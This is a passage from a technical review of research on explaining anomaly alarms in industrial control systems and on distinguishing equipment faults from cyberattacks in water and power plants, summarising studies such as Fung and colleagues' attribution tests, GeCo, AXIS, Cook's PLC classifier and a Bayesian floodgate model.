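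*A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) was meant to provide a comprehensive public collection, which had been lacking, but it covers only incidents that were disclosed, documented and malicious. A collection built this way leaves out false accusations like the one in Illinois, so it cannot show how many suspected attacks turn out to be faults.

The people who describe an incident often have a stake in what caused it. A utility facing prosecution may prefer to blame an attack, while a government may report a fault rather than admit that an enemy got in. In 2022 the Khuzestan Steel Company in Iran reported that it had stopped an attack without damage, but the group that claimed responsibility published a video that appeared to show molten steel and a fire inside the plant. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the video showed the effect of an attack, an ordinary accident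 or something unrelated to the company's report.

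## Tests of methods that explain alarms

In the five incidents, the hard part was finding the cause. Researchers have tried to put more of the information needed to find it into the alarm. The most common method is attribution, which ranks the sensors and actuators by how much they contributed to the alarm. Other researchers build detectors whose model of the plant an engineer can read, or use a language model to turn an alarm into a few sentences.

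### Calculating an attribution

The simplest attribution ranks the sensors and actuators from largest to smallest reconstruction error, which the detector already calculates. Suppose the example tank's level meter has an error of 0.5, and its inflow meter and valve have errors of 0.1 each, all on a common scale. The level meter accounts for 0.25 of the total squared error of 0.27, or 93%, and the operator would see it at the top of the list.

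This ranking shows which readings differ from their predictions, but the trouble may have begun elsewhere. The detector predicts each reading from the recent history of all of them, so a false level reading can cause a large error for a pump that is running normally.

Perturbation methods change the detector's inputs and record how its output responds. One of them, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. If the detector predicts a water level 50 mm higher than it would for typical inputs, and only the level history and the valve's state matter, SHAP divides the 50 mm between those two inputs.

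1. With the actual level history and a typical valve state, the prediction rises by 20 mm. With the actual valve state and a typical level history, it rises by 10 mm. With both actual inputs, it rises by 50 mm.
2. If the level history comes first, it adds 20 mm and the valve adds the remaining 30 mm. If the valve comes first, it adds 10 mm and the level history adds 40 mm.
3. Averaged over both orders, the level history contributes 30 mm and the valve 20 mm.

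Fifty-one sensors and actuators have about two quadrillion combinations, so SHAP estimates the values from a sample of them. LEMNA, another perturbation method, creates many slightly altered copies of the input, records the detector's output for each and fits a simpler model to the results. The simpler model's weights become the scores.

Gradient methods need access to the neural network's internals. They calculate how fast the total error grows as one input increases. If raising an input by 0.01 raises the error by 0.03, the input's gradient is 3. A saliency map ranks the inputs by gradient. A plant whose vendor keeps the network secret could not use a gradient method, but it could still use SHAP or LEMNA if it can feed the detector its own inputs.

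### 156 manipulated devices

Earlier tests of attribution were small. In one study of ten attacks on SWaT, the manipulated device was near the top of the error ranking in eight. Another study used only two attacks.

For a 2024 experiment, Fung and colleagues collected 156 manipulations, each of which temporarily replaced the value of one sensor or actuator. Of these, 43 came from SWaT, 24 from WADI, and 89 from a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, a model chemical plant. In the simulator, the researchers manipulated sensors and actuators at four strengths and let the simulated plant respond.

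They trained five detectors on normal data. Three were neural networks that predict the plant's next state from the previous 50 readings: a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), which carry a memory from one reading to the next. The other two, PASAD and an autoregressive model (AR), treat each sensor separately. The AR model predicts each sensor from its own past.

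Whenever a detector caught a manipulation, Fung and colleagues ranked the devices by their error at the moment of the alarm.

| Detector | Manipulations caught | Manipulated device ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% |

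Even a list of ten devices omitted the manipulated one more than a quarter of the time. AR and PASAD probably did worst because they do not account for the connections between devices. When the rest of the plant reacts to a manipulation, every reacting sensor looks abnormal when considered alone.

For all three neural networks, the plain error ranking at the moment of the alarm put the manipulated device nearer the top of the list, on average, than the more elaborate methods (SHAP, LEMNA and the saliency map) did. Fung and colleagues measured this by dividing the device's place in the list by the number of devices and averaging the result over all manipulations. In a plant with 51 devices, an average rank of 0.1 means about fifth place.

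### How the origin gets lost

Much of the trouble comes from the timing of the alarm. The attribution methods use a window of 50 readings that ends at the alarm. If the alarm comes five readings after the manipulation begins, the first 45 readings in the window are normal and carry little information about it. If the alarm comes late, the window mostly shows the manipulation's consequences. The CNN detected 52 of its 103 manipulations within the first 50 readings, but 41 only after 100 or more.

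Controllers that act on a false reading spread its effects. In one SWaT attack, the attackers raised a chemical sensor's reading, which shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger the GRU detector. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when many other readings had drifted from their expected values.

Fung and colleagues repeated the calculation with a window that begins exactly when the manipulation does. The table gives the average ranks for the CNN, and lower ranks are better. Its last column covers manipulations that the detector missed.

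| Method | Window ends at the alarm | Window begins with the manipulation | Same window, missed manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranking | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.334 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.106 |

LEMNA's average rank improved from 0.246 to 0.112, or from about 13th place to about sixth in a plant with 51 devices. But only someone with a labelled recording knows when the manipulation started. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest applying attribution afterwards to historian data, where an engineer can try different starting times. LEMNA also ranked the manipulated devices about as well when the detector had missed the manipulation as when it had caught it. This could help an engineer who already suspects a particular hour, but not an operator waiting for an alarm.

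Accuracy also depended on the kind of device. With the window in the better position, LEMNA's average rank for the CNN was 0.085 for sensors, 0.034 for actuators with continuous settings and 0.291 for actuators with a few fixed states, such as an on-off valve. Fung and colleagues suspect that the methods do badly on valves because they treat "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale. Attribution is therefore weakest in one of the tank's four cases, where the attacker holds the valve open.

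Small manipulations were harder to locate than large ones. Manipulating several devices at once also made the rankings less accurate, and LEMNA's average rank worsened from 0.070 for single manipulations to 0.252 for multiple ones. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) proposes a method for water systems that accounts for interactions between devices.

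### Combining the rankings

No single method was best for every device and moment, so Fung and colleagues combined three. Their ensemble puts the scores from the error ranking, the saliency map and LEMNA on a common scale and adds them. For actuators, where the error ranking is weak, it first multiplies the saliency map and LEMNA scores by a factor (2.5 worked well). A sensor with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, in that order, gets a total of 0.8, while an actuator with the same scores gets 0.1 + 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.85.

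The ensemble outperformed each of its parts and did best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. That delay would hardly matter for the example tank, which takes about 17 minutes to overflow. In Fung and colleagues' rough comparison for the LSTM on SWaT, the error ranking left the manipulated device out of a list of five about 50% of the time, and the ensemble did so about 30% of the time.

### What seven practitioners thought of imperfect lists

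Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems to find out whether such a list would be useful. Most were security specialists, engineers or consultants, and none gave their role as plant control-room operator. Participants saw a sample list for an attack on SWaT, which covered 34 devices in the version used here. The researchers varied the list's length and its miss rate, meaning how often it would leave out the manipulated device. Participants rated each combination from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful).

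| Devices shown | High miss rate | Medium miss rate | Low miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70% missed) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of five was rated 4.14 at a miss rate of 10% and 1.57 at a miss rate of 50%. The ensemble did not reach the accuracy of the 10% case. It roughly matched the medium miss rate, at which a list of five was rated 2.57, between "slightly" and "moderately" useful.

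Participants also preferred shorter lists. At a miss rate of 10%, a list of five devices scored 4.14 and a list of twenty scored 3.14. A list of all 34 devices scored only 2.43, even though it never misses.

These ratings are opinions about a hypothetical display. Nobody diagnosed an alarm with and without it, so the survey does not show whether it would improve decisions. Participants did complain about false alarms and alerts that lacked context, much as practitioners did in the later interviews by Fung and colleagues.

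### Detectors that engineers can read

A detector with a readable model needs less explanation afterwards. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, describe how GeCo searches a normal recording for equations. For each process value, it finds the formula that best predicts the next reading from the current one and a few others. For the first tank in SWaT, with the level in millimetres and the flows in cubic metres an hour, GeCo found:

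next level = level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

An engineer can check this against the physics. With readings one second apart, the inflow factor implies a tank with a base of about 1.45 square metres, and the outflow factor implies 1.41. These figures should agree, and they nearly do. The engineer can also compare them with the real tank. According to Wolsing and colleagues, experts from Singapore's water utility had worked for months on a model of SWaT without success.

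For each process value, GeCo adds up the amounts by which prediction errors exceed their usual size and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. Each alarm is therefore tied to one process value and the formula that predicts it. When an attacker falsified a pressure meter in SWaT, GeCo raised alarms for that meter and for the level of the next tank. To measure how well alarms locate the manipulated value, Wolsing and colleagues drew a network that links each value to the values in its formula. Averaged over four datasets, the alarms were half a link away from the manipulated value.

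GeCo's readable formulas did not make it less accurate in tests by Wolsing and colleagues. On SWaT, it found 86% of the attacks and raised four false alarms, far fewer than Invariant or the neural network of Kim and colleagues. A set of 33 rules that experts had written by hand found 53% of the attacks with three false alarms. However, Wolsing and colleagues chose two of GeCo's settings separately for each dataset, so it might perform less well in a plant. Searching for the formulas also takes a long time in larger plants. With 128 processor threads, it took 15 hours for SWaT and 47 days for WADI, which has more than twice as many process values.

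Wolsing and colleagues then interviewed six people from their professional and personal networks, with jobs such as testbed engineer, security consultant and network planner. After an introduction to the tank and to GeCo, each person received four alarms in random order, three from real SWaT attacks and one false. The participants had to explain the attack and say how they would respond.

They explained 17 of the 18 attack cases correctly. Three of the six recognised the false alarm, and two more said they could not find an attack. All of them proposed sensible next steps, such as checking the real water level or switching a pump on and off to see whether the readings changed to match.

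This test is more informative than a survey because the participants' answers could be wrong. But it had no comparison group without GeCo, and the tank has so few devices that the participants might have managed with plain readings. None of the alarms came from a fault, and people who have to explain an attack have little reason to consider a broken meter, so the study doesn't show whether GeCo helps anyone tell faults from attacks.

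### A water tool and a power-plant dashboard

WaXAI, a tool that University of Bristol researchers presented in 2024, adds explanations to detectors for water systems. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes two detectors running side by side on SWaT data. One is a neural network that raises fewer false alarms, and the other is a statistical method that finds more attacks. Together they missed only one attack.

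After an alarm, WaXAI applies SHAP and up to three similar methods to find the readings responsible. An operator could therefore receive several rankings for one alarm, and Fung and colleagues' results suggest they may disagree. The university reported in 2024 that the team was developing a score for how correct and confident the explanations seem. Neither account mentions a test with operators.

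Power-plant operators did judge a similar tool. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe it in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* as a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit of the coal plant in Boxberg, Germany. Its detector is a neural network trained on normal operation. For each anomaly, the dashboard shows how much each signal contributed, a signal's actual and expected values over time, similar past anomalies and the ordinary alarms from the same period.

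In September 2023, the researchers interviewed five operators, with a few months to 40 years of experience, for about 15 minutes each. All five gave the highest rating to the chart of signal contributions, because it shows where to send a field operator. They also valued the list of related alarms, which they otherwise have to search for by hand, and the comparison with the expected course, which their normal screens do not show directly.

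The dashboard let the operators mark an anomaly as a false alarm, but they worried that colleagues who always object would train the detector to stop reporting real problems. All of them wanted the tool to alert people but never intervene by itself.

This is good evidence that operators want to know where to look, but weaker evidence that the dashboard helps. The dashboard ran on exported data, and the operators only rated it. Nobody timed or checked a diagnosis. The operators' examples were ordinary plant problems, such as varying coal quality, so an attack was not among the possible explanations.

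### Language models that describe alarms

An attribution is still a list of device codes. *AXIS*, a master's dissertation by Dutta (2025), in *AXIS*, turns it into text. (A different work of the same name, *AXIS* (2025), explains anomalies in time series generally.) Dutta's system works in three steps:

1. A neural detector raises an alarm, and the ensemble of Fung and colleagues ranks the devices.
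2. The system looks up the top device in a collection of 230 documents. These include technical descriptions of SWaT and the 83 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. A language model, GPT-4o mini, writes a summary with possible causes, consequences and countermeasures.

Dutta tested the system on eight SWaT attacks for which the correct device was already ranked first. It scored 5 out of 6 for correct content, compared with 3.5 for a version with a simpler document search. Most of the gain came from naming the right attack technique. The system did less well on the physical consequences, scoring 1.25 out of 2.

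Six people with little or no experience of control systems then rated the explanations. Their confidence that they understood the problem was 4.50 out of 5 with the full system and 3.00 with the attribution alone. The study did not check whether they understood it correctly.

A further test shows why confidence is a poor measure. Attackers had manipulated two chemical sensors, but the attribution method ranked a different sensor first. Given only that sensor, the language model wrote a plausible account of a minor disturbance in conductivity and missed the attack. Given the top three sensors, it identified the two manipulated ones as the main issue. The six raters never saw the wrong account, so it is unknown whether they would have believed it.

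AXIS also has a weakness in plants where faults are much more common than attacks. It searches for a matching attack technique after every alarm, so it would probably suggest one even if a worn valve caused the alarm.

*Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) restricts the language model more tightly. Its detector checks written rules, such as "inflow approximates the change in tank level", and tracks how long each has been broken. GPT-5-mini writes its explanation from this information alone and has to cite the rules it relies on, so an operator can check the text against them. The model has no influence on the alarm. The paper does not list a test with operators among its contributions.

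*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* reports one example from SWaT in detail. The language model named a valve and a pump as the most plausible sources of an abnormal tank level, and the attack log confirms that the attackers had manipulated the valve. One case is not enough to estimate how often the model would be right.

*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) tested a method for explaining alarms on 260 simulated incidents. Ordinary detection algorithms decided whether the process had changed, an instrument had failed or the data had become corrupted on its way to the screen, and were right in 90% of cases. Four language models then explained the decision in a few sentences. A program checked the explanations and replaced any that named a different cause or quoted a number missing from the evidence. It accepted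 1,296 of 1,300 explanations.

Klymenko also asked the models to name the cause themselves. They were right in 47% to 59% of cases with the same evidence, and in 5% to 41% with only the raw readings. Two of the models named the instrument as the cause almost every time when they had only the readings. All four were small enough to run on one graphics card, so a stronger model might do better.

Klymenko rated 50 of the explanatory texts and found only four that misdescribed the evidence. But in the 26 incidents where the algorithms had chosen the wrong cause, the accepted texts repeated that cause, as the checking program required. No operators rated the texts.

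### Where to look, and what remains open

The tests with people measured different things, and few measured decisions.

| Source | Who took part | What they did | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | 7 practitioners | Rated hypothetical lists | Not measured |
| Wolsing and colleagues | 6 engineers and IT specialists | Explained attacks and a false alarm | Answers checked, no comparison group |
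| Dix and colleagues | 5 power-plant operators | Rated a dashboard | Not measured |
| Dutta | 6 people with little or no experience | Rated explanations | Not measured |

*ContextBuddy* (2025) used a better test. Thirteen people sorted alerts from ordinary computer networks into real and false ones with different kinds of help, and their accuracy ranged from 65.4% to 86.5% depending on the help. Only one of them had used an intrusion detection system before, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. The same design would work in a plant's training simulator, with operators diagnosing faults and attacks with and without an attribution.

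For now, attribution is only a partial guide to where an operator should look, because a short list of suspects omits the manipulated device often enough that the operator cannot ignore the other devices.

Locating a problem does not show the operator what to do about it. In the GeCo study, participants worked out the next steps from their own knowledge of pumps and valves. AXIS generates countermeasures, but nobody has tested them in a plant.

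The operator must also work out why the device behaves abnormally. The Boxberg dashboard comes closest to identifying the cause when it finds a similar past anomaly. If the plant's log book shows that a clogged coal mill caused the earlier one, the operator has a good first guess. This works for recurring faults but is of little use for attacks.

Attribution also does not identify who caused the problem, if anyone did. Two practitioners in Fung and colleagues' survey suggested sending attributions to the system where security staff collect logs, so that an analyst could see both together. The analyst may need the logs even when the technical diagnosis is correct. If Klymenko's detectors show that a value changed between the instrument and the screen, an attacker or a software error may have caused the change. Klymenko had corrected such errors in a widely used type of industrial communication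 software.

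## Tests of methods that tell faults from attacks

An attribution may lead an operator to the right valve without showing whether somebody is interfering with it. Few researchers have worked on this question, partly because engineers study fault diagnosis and security researchers study attack detection as separate fields.

Lucke's thesis, *Industrial fault detection and diagnosis using alarms and process measurements*, is typical of work from the engineering side. It aims to make fault diagnosis reliable enough for wider industrial use, and its stated concerns do not include attacks. Lucke ran tests on an oil and gas separation plant. On the security side, Lamberts and colleagues deliberately excluded faults from their count of 609 papers, although they mention that some other surveys treat faults and attacks alike.

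Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, asked 19 people, including testbed researchers, security experts and engineers at steel and water plants, whether they had any way to tell an attack from a fault. Eighteen said they had not adopted one or had not come across one that was even nearly robust.

Plants respond very differently to faults and attacks. Engineers at production plants said that they usually treat an unexplained deviation as a maintenance matter and keep the process running, whereas a suspected attack can shut a plant down for hours. Staff who mistake a fault for an attack may therefore stop production unnecessarily, and the opposite mistake can let the attacker carry on.

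### Clues in the process data

Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou show recordings from two pressure sensors in a water distribution testbed, one made during a staged leak attack and the other during a fault that resembled a leak. A statistical detector cannot tell the recordings apart.

They suggest several clues that might still separate faults from attacks, but did not test them. A fault is often sudden and random, while an attacker may act for longer to do real damage. A fault also tends to start in one device, whereas an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to manipulate several related devices at once. If the inlet valve of the example tank jams, the inflow meter shows the effect. If only the inflow meter breaks, the valve keeps working normally and the two readings no longer match.

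These clues are weak against a careful attacker, who could falsify the valve's reported position and the inflow so that they match and the valve appears jammed to the operator. Faults also aren't always sudden. The inlet valve at SWaT, for example, slowed down over several years.

### Classifiers trained on both causes

Another approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of faults and attacks. Much of this work concerns power grids, where faults are common and equipment misses some of them. In a solar installation, for example, a short circuit between two lines melts a fuse if the current is large enough. In weak sunlight, the panels may produce too little current, and the fault goes unnoticed.

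A well-known public dataset comes from a small power system that Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory set up for research. Its 37 scenarios consist of 28 attacks, eight natural events such as short circuits and line maintenance, and one case of normal operation. In some of the attacks, the researchers falsified measurements to imitate a short circuit. A classifier trained on this data therefore has to handle attacks made to look like faults, which is rare in this field, but it learns only the imitations that the researchers thought of.

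Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, review other attempts for power systems. Some compare measurements with physical laws, but perform poorly on noisy signals. Others learn from past measurements, including a neural network trained on outage records from protection relays, the devices that disconnect a faulty line. Ahsan and colleagues object that the training data usually contains far more examples of some causes than of others, which reduces accuracy, and that the results are hard to explain.

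### What a controller's logs add

Cook (2023), in *Anomaly diagnosis in industrial control systems for digital forensics*, a thesis from the University of Glasgow, tested a classifier that mostly ignores the physical process. The testbed imitates a water treatment plant and uses PLCs from two manufacturers, Siemens and Allen-Bradley. The method has two steps:

1. A program reads the PLC's registers, the memory cells that hold sensor readings, commands and timers. It compares them with normal operation and raises an alarm at unfamiliar combinations.
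2. A classifier then labels the anomaly a fault or an attack from four figures: the average size of the PLC's network packets, the number of replies to read requests, the number of replies to write requests, and the number of entries in the PLC's own log.

Cook left the registers out of the second step because faults and attacks both disturb them.

The test data consisted of 50 attacks, 50 faults and 140 examples of normal operation. The F1 score, averaged over three types of classifier, was 0.98 for faults and 0.88 for attacks. Cook shuffled the values of one figure at a time to find out which mattered. Shuffling the log entries lowered the accuracy of the best classifier by 31.5 percentage points, and shuffling the write replies lowered it by 22.1. The other two figures mattered much less. Many log entries suggested a fault, and many write replies suggested an attack.

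However, the staged events made this pattern likely. Cook produced the faults manually at the PLC by stopping it, turning its key switch or simulating a missing hardware module. PLC manufacturers design the logs to record such events. The attacks all wrote false values to the registers over the network. A jammed valve might cause neither a log entry nor unusual traffic, so the classifier would have little evidence for identifying the fault. An engineer who changes a set point also sends a write request, and the classifier could label this an attack.

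The equal numbers of faults and attacks also make the result look better than it would in a plant where faults are more common. If the classifier mistook 2% of faults for attacks, a plant with 50 faults and one attack a year would get about as many false attack verdicts as correct ones.

Another of Cook's experiments shows why the network figures are useful. An attack program read the PLC's current values and kept writing them back, which froze the process. If the pump filling a tank was running when the attack began, it would keep running until the tank overflowed. The first step missed the attack because every register value also occurs in normal operation. It detected the attack when Cook added write requests to its inputs.

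The first step runs almost in real time, but the second works only after the event, because some PLCs store their log on a memory card that staff can read only when the PLC has stopped.

Cook's former group has continued this work. The University of Glasgow's page *Data Driven Anomaly Detection and Explainability* describes models that represent a plant as a network of connected devices and combine several kinds of data. It lists a 2025 paper by Cook and Dimitrios Pezaros on tracing how records in a control system relate to one another, and a 2026 paper on combining data types. The effects of a fault may still be indistinguishable from those of an advanced attack, according to the page.

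### Joining network and process data

Classifiers need examples of each cause, which plants rarely have. Müller, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *CyPhERS*, avoid this problem by training only on normal operation and using written rules to interpret the anomalies. Their system monitors the water level in each tank and the traffic of each network device separately. It notes whether a value is too high or too low and whether data is missing. An operator or a program then compares the pattern with rules such as these:

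| Abnormal process readings | Abnormal traffic | Signs of an intruder in the traffic | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Physical fault |
| No | Yes | No | Fault in a network device |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fault in a network device that affects the process |
| No | Yes | Yes | Attack that has not affected the process |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Attack that affects the process |

Signs of an intruder include messages to or from an unknown device and unusual connection requests from a known one. More detailed rules cover particular events. For example, if one tank is too empty while the tank connected to it is too full, and the network traffic is normal, the likely cause is a leak or a failed valve or pump between them.

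Müller and colleagues tested the rules on recordings of 20 attacks and nine faults in a laboratory system with eight tanks. The faults were leaks and breakdowns of sensors or pumps. The detection system had learned normal operation from about 57 minutes of data. Müller and colleagues report that they could use the patterns to identify all the types of attack and fault and to locate the affected devices. In attacks that altered messages between two PLCs, the traffic became abnormal before the water levels did, which could give staff time to react.

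They gave no accuracy score because some labels in the dataset were wrong. According to the labels, for example, one attack affected the link between a PLC and a flow sensor that do not communicate with each other. In another recording, three tanks behaved abnormally throughout without any label. The rules suggested a physical fault, but this cannot be checked from the recording.

The events also came much closer together than they would in a plant. The three test recordings last about 96 minutes in total, with an event about every three minutes on average. In two cases, the effects of an attack on one pair of tanks were still visible when a fault occurred elsewhere, which made the fault harder to recognise.

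The rules need no examples of attacks, so they can also be applied to new types of attack. But they depend heavily on signs of an intruder. In the recordings, researchers launched the attacks from an additional computer, which appeared in the traffic as an unknown device. An attacker working from an engineer's own workstation might leave no such sign, and the rules would then classify the attack as a physical fault.

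Combining network traffic with process data does not by itself separate faults from attacks. Berge and Li, in *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning*, used both kinds of data from SWaT and found more of the attacks. But their models only classified data as "attack" or "normal", so the experiment did not test whether they could tell faults from attacks.

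### Comparing copies of a measurement

Ahsan and colleagues use a different kind of evidence in their own method, which is for the software that utilities use to manage solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. A measurement leaves copies in at least three places: the device that took it, the network packet that carried it, and the log of the software that received it. An analyst compares these copies with each other and with past normal values.

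They worked through five invented incidents. The table shows one measured value, its magnitude, in three of them.

| Incident | At the device | In the packet and the software log | Analyst's conclusion | True cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1,972,302 | 1,972,302 | Fault | Fault |
| False data sent over the network | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | Attack | Attack |
| Fault, with an attacker altering the packet | 1,972,302 | 1,896,739 | Attack | Fault |

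In the first incident, all copies of the value agree, but it is far outside the normal range, so the analyst concludes that something is physically wrong. In the second, the value changed on its way to the software.

The other two incidents involved attacks on the software's memory. The device and the packet agreed on the measurement, but a value the software had calculated from it did not fit. To find such errors, a program first graphs the software variables that depend on the measurement. For the example incidents, it reduced the graph from 57 points to 41 by removing less important ones. The analyst then checks the points along the path that the incident affected.

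The last incident in the table shows how an attacker can mislead this method. There was a real fault, but the attacker also altered the packet slightly, and the analyst blamed the attack. That answer is partly right, but a utility that looked only for the intruder would leave the fault unrepaired. The method assumes a single main cause, but a fault and an attack can happen at the same time.

An attacker could also make the method diagnose a fault by falsifying the measurement at the device itself, so that all three copies show the same false value. A software error can alter a value on its way through the network, and the method would probably count this as an attack.

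Ahsan and colleagues created synthetic records for all five incidents and did not calculate accuracy. They plan to develop a larger benchmark with an industry partner.

### Asking experts for the probabilities

Operators of plants that have no data on attacks can draw on expert knowledge instead. Chockalingam's *Distinguishing Attacks and Failures in Industrial Control Systems* develops a method for doing this in water infrastructure. It uses Bayesian networks, which link possible causes to evidence through probabilities. *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* applies the method to Dutch floodgates. Once the operator knows that a sensor is reporting the wrong water level, the model estimates whether the cause is an attack or a technical failure.

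The model has three layers. The top layer contains circumstances that make one cause more likely, such as easy access to the sensor or poor maintenance. The middle layer contains the cause. The bottom layer contains test results, such as whether the reading becomes correct after someone cleans the sensor, or whether a second sensor is wrong too.

The experts named 14 types of circumstance. If each is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, too many to ask about. The researchers sorted the circumstances into eight groups, which left 256 combinations. They then assumed that each group acts independently, so this part of the model needed only nine probabilities: one for each group, and one for attacks that none of the groups explains.

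A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose the probability of an unexplained attack is 0.05, and easy access to the sensor leads to an attack with a probability of 0.4. Poor maintenance makes a technical failure more likely and halves the probability of an attack.

1. The probability of an attack from the first two is 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.43.
2. With poor maintenance, this falls to 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.215, or about 22%.
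3. Cleaning the sensor now corrects the reading. If this happens in 60% of technical failures and 5% of attacks, the probability of an attack falls to about 2%.

Ten people who worked on the safety or security of control systems in the Dutch water sector supplied the probabilities for the real model, and the researchers averaged their answers. They had to rely on experts because the sector reported few or no attacks and did not share its records of attacks or technical failures.

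The researchers then tried the model on two imaginary cases. In the first, unauthorised people could not easily reach the sensor, maintenance was poor, and cleaning solved the problem. The model gave a technical failure as the more likely cause. In the second, the cable was easy to reach, maintenance was good, and the second sensor was also wrong. The model gave an attack as more likely. These answers show that the model follows the experts' reasoning, but the researchers had no real floodgate or testbed on which to check whether that reasoning is right.

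An attacker who knew about the cleaning test could also pass it by restoring the correct reading as soon as a technician arrived. The probabilities apply only to one type of floodgate at one level of threat, so another plant would need estimates from its own experts.

### Evidence from outside the process

| Source | Faults | Did the attacker try to resemble a fault? | Types of event not seen before |
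|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Staged by hand on a testbed | No | Uncertain, because the classifier learned from three kinds of fault and one basic kind of attack |
| Müller and colleagues | Staged on a laboratory system | Not a stated aim | Possible, if they leave the expected traces |
| Ahsan and colleagues | Invented records | No, but in one case an attack hid a fault | Possible, if an analyst recognises them |
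| Floodgate model | Imaginary cases | No | Only for incorrect water levels |

None of these tests used faults from a working plant. Most also made the task easier by using attacks that were not designed to look like faults.

Still, the methods all rely on evidence other than process values. Cook's classifier does not use process values, the rules of Müller and colleagues depend on spotting unknown devices in the traffic, and Ahsan and colleagues need the packets and software logs. This evidence is useful because a login or a command is a trace of somebody's action, while a fault and an attack can have the same effects on the process.

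A changed controller program is particularly good evidence. Cook found that the program stays the same during normal operation, while the registers change constantly. If the program in the PLC differs from the plant's saved copy, somebody has almost certainly changed it. Reading the program from the Siemens PLC took at most four seconds and hardly affected the network.

The changed program does not show whether the person who changed it was allowed to. The plant needs a work order or a colleague who remembers the job to establish that. Müller and colleagues suggest adding maintenance schedules to their system to account for human error, but did not test this. None of the methods described here used work orders. All such evidence must also already exist when something goes wrong, and in Maroochy it did not.

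### Leaving the decision to people

In practice, people make this diagnosis. According to Ahsan and colleagues, analysts in the power industry combine the results of anomaly detectors with information from the software and the network, and do not treat any single tool's output as final. The work is slow because much of it is manual. Ahsan and colleagues' method automates part of it, but an analyst still chooses which part of the software to examine and draws the conclusion. The five incidents do not show whether two analysts would reach the same conclusion.

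The US Department of Energy's CyOTE programme teaches energy companies a similar procedure. Staff start with something odd, collect what different departments know about it, and decide whether to treat it as a possible attack or as an ordinary reliability problem. Idaho National Laboratory's study of the Maroochy spills comes from this programme. Such studies can show which early signs could have been found, but their authors already know the cause was an attack. A fair test would also include faults and hide the cause from the people deciding.

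Cook points out that, to keep the plant running, staff may replace a PLC that seems broken, and that this destroys the data in its memory. If the cause was an attack, the best evidence is gone. Copying the registers took Cook about 0.4 seconds, so a technician with the right software could save them before removing the PLC, whether a fault or an attack seems more likely.
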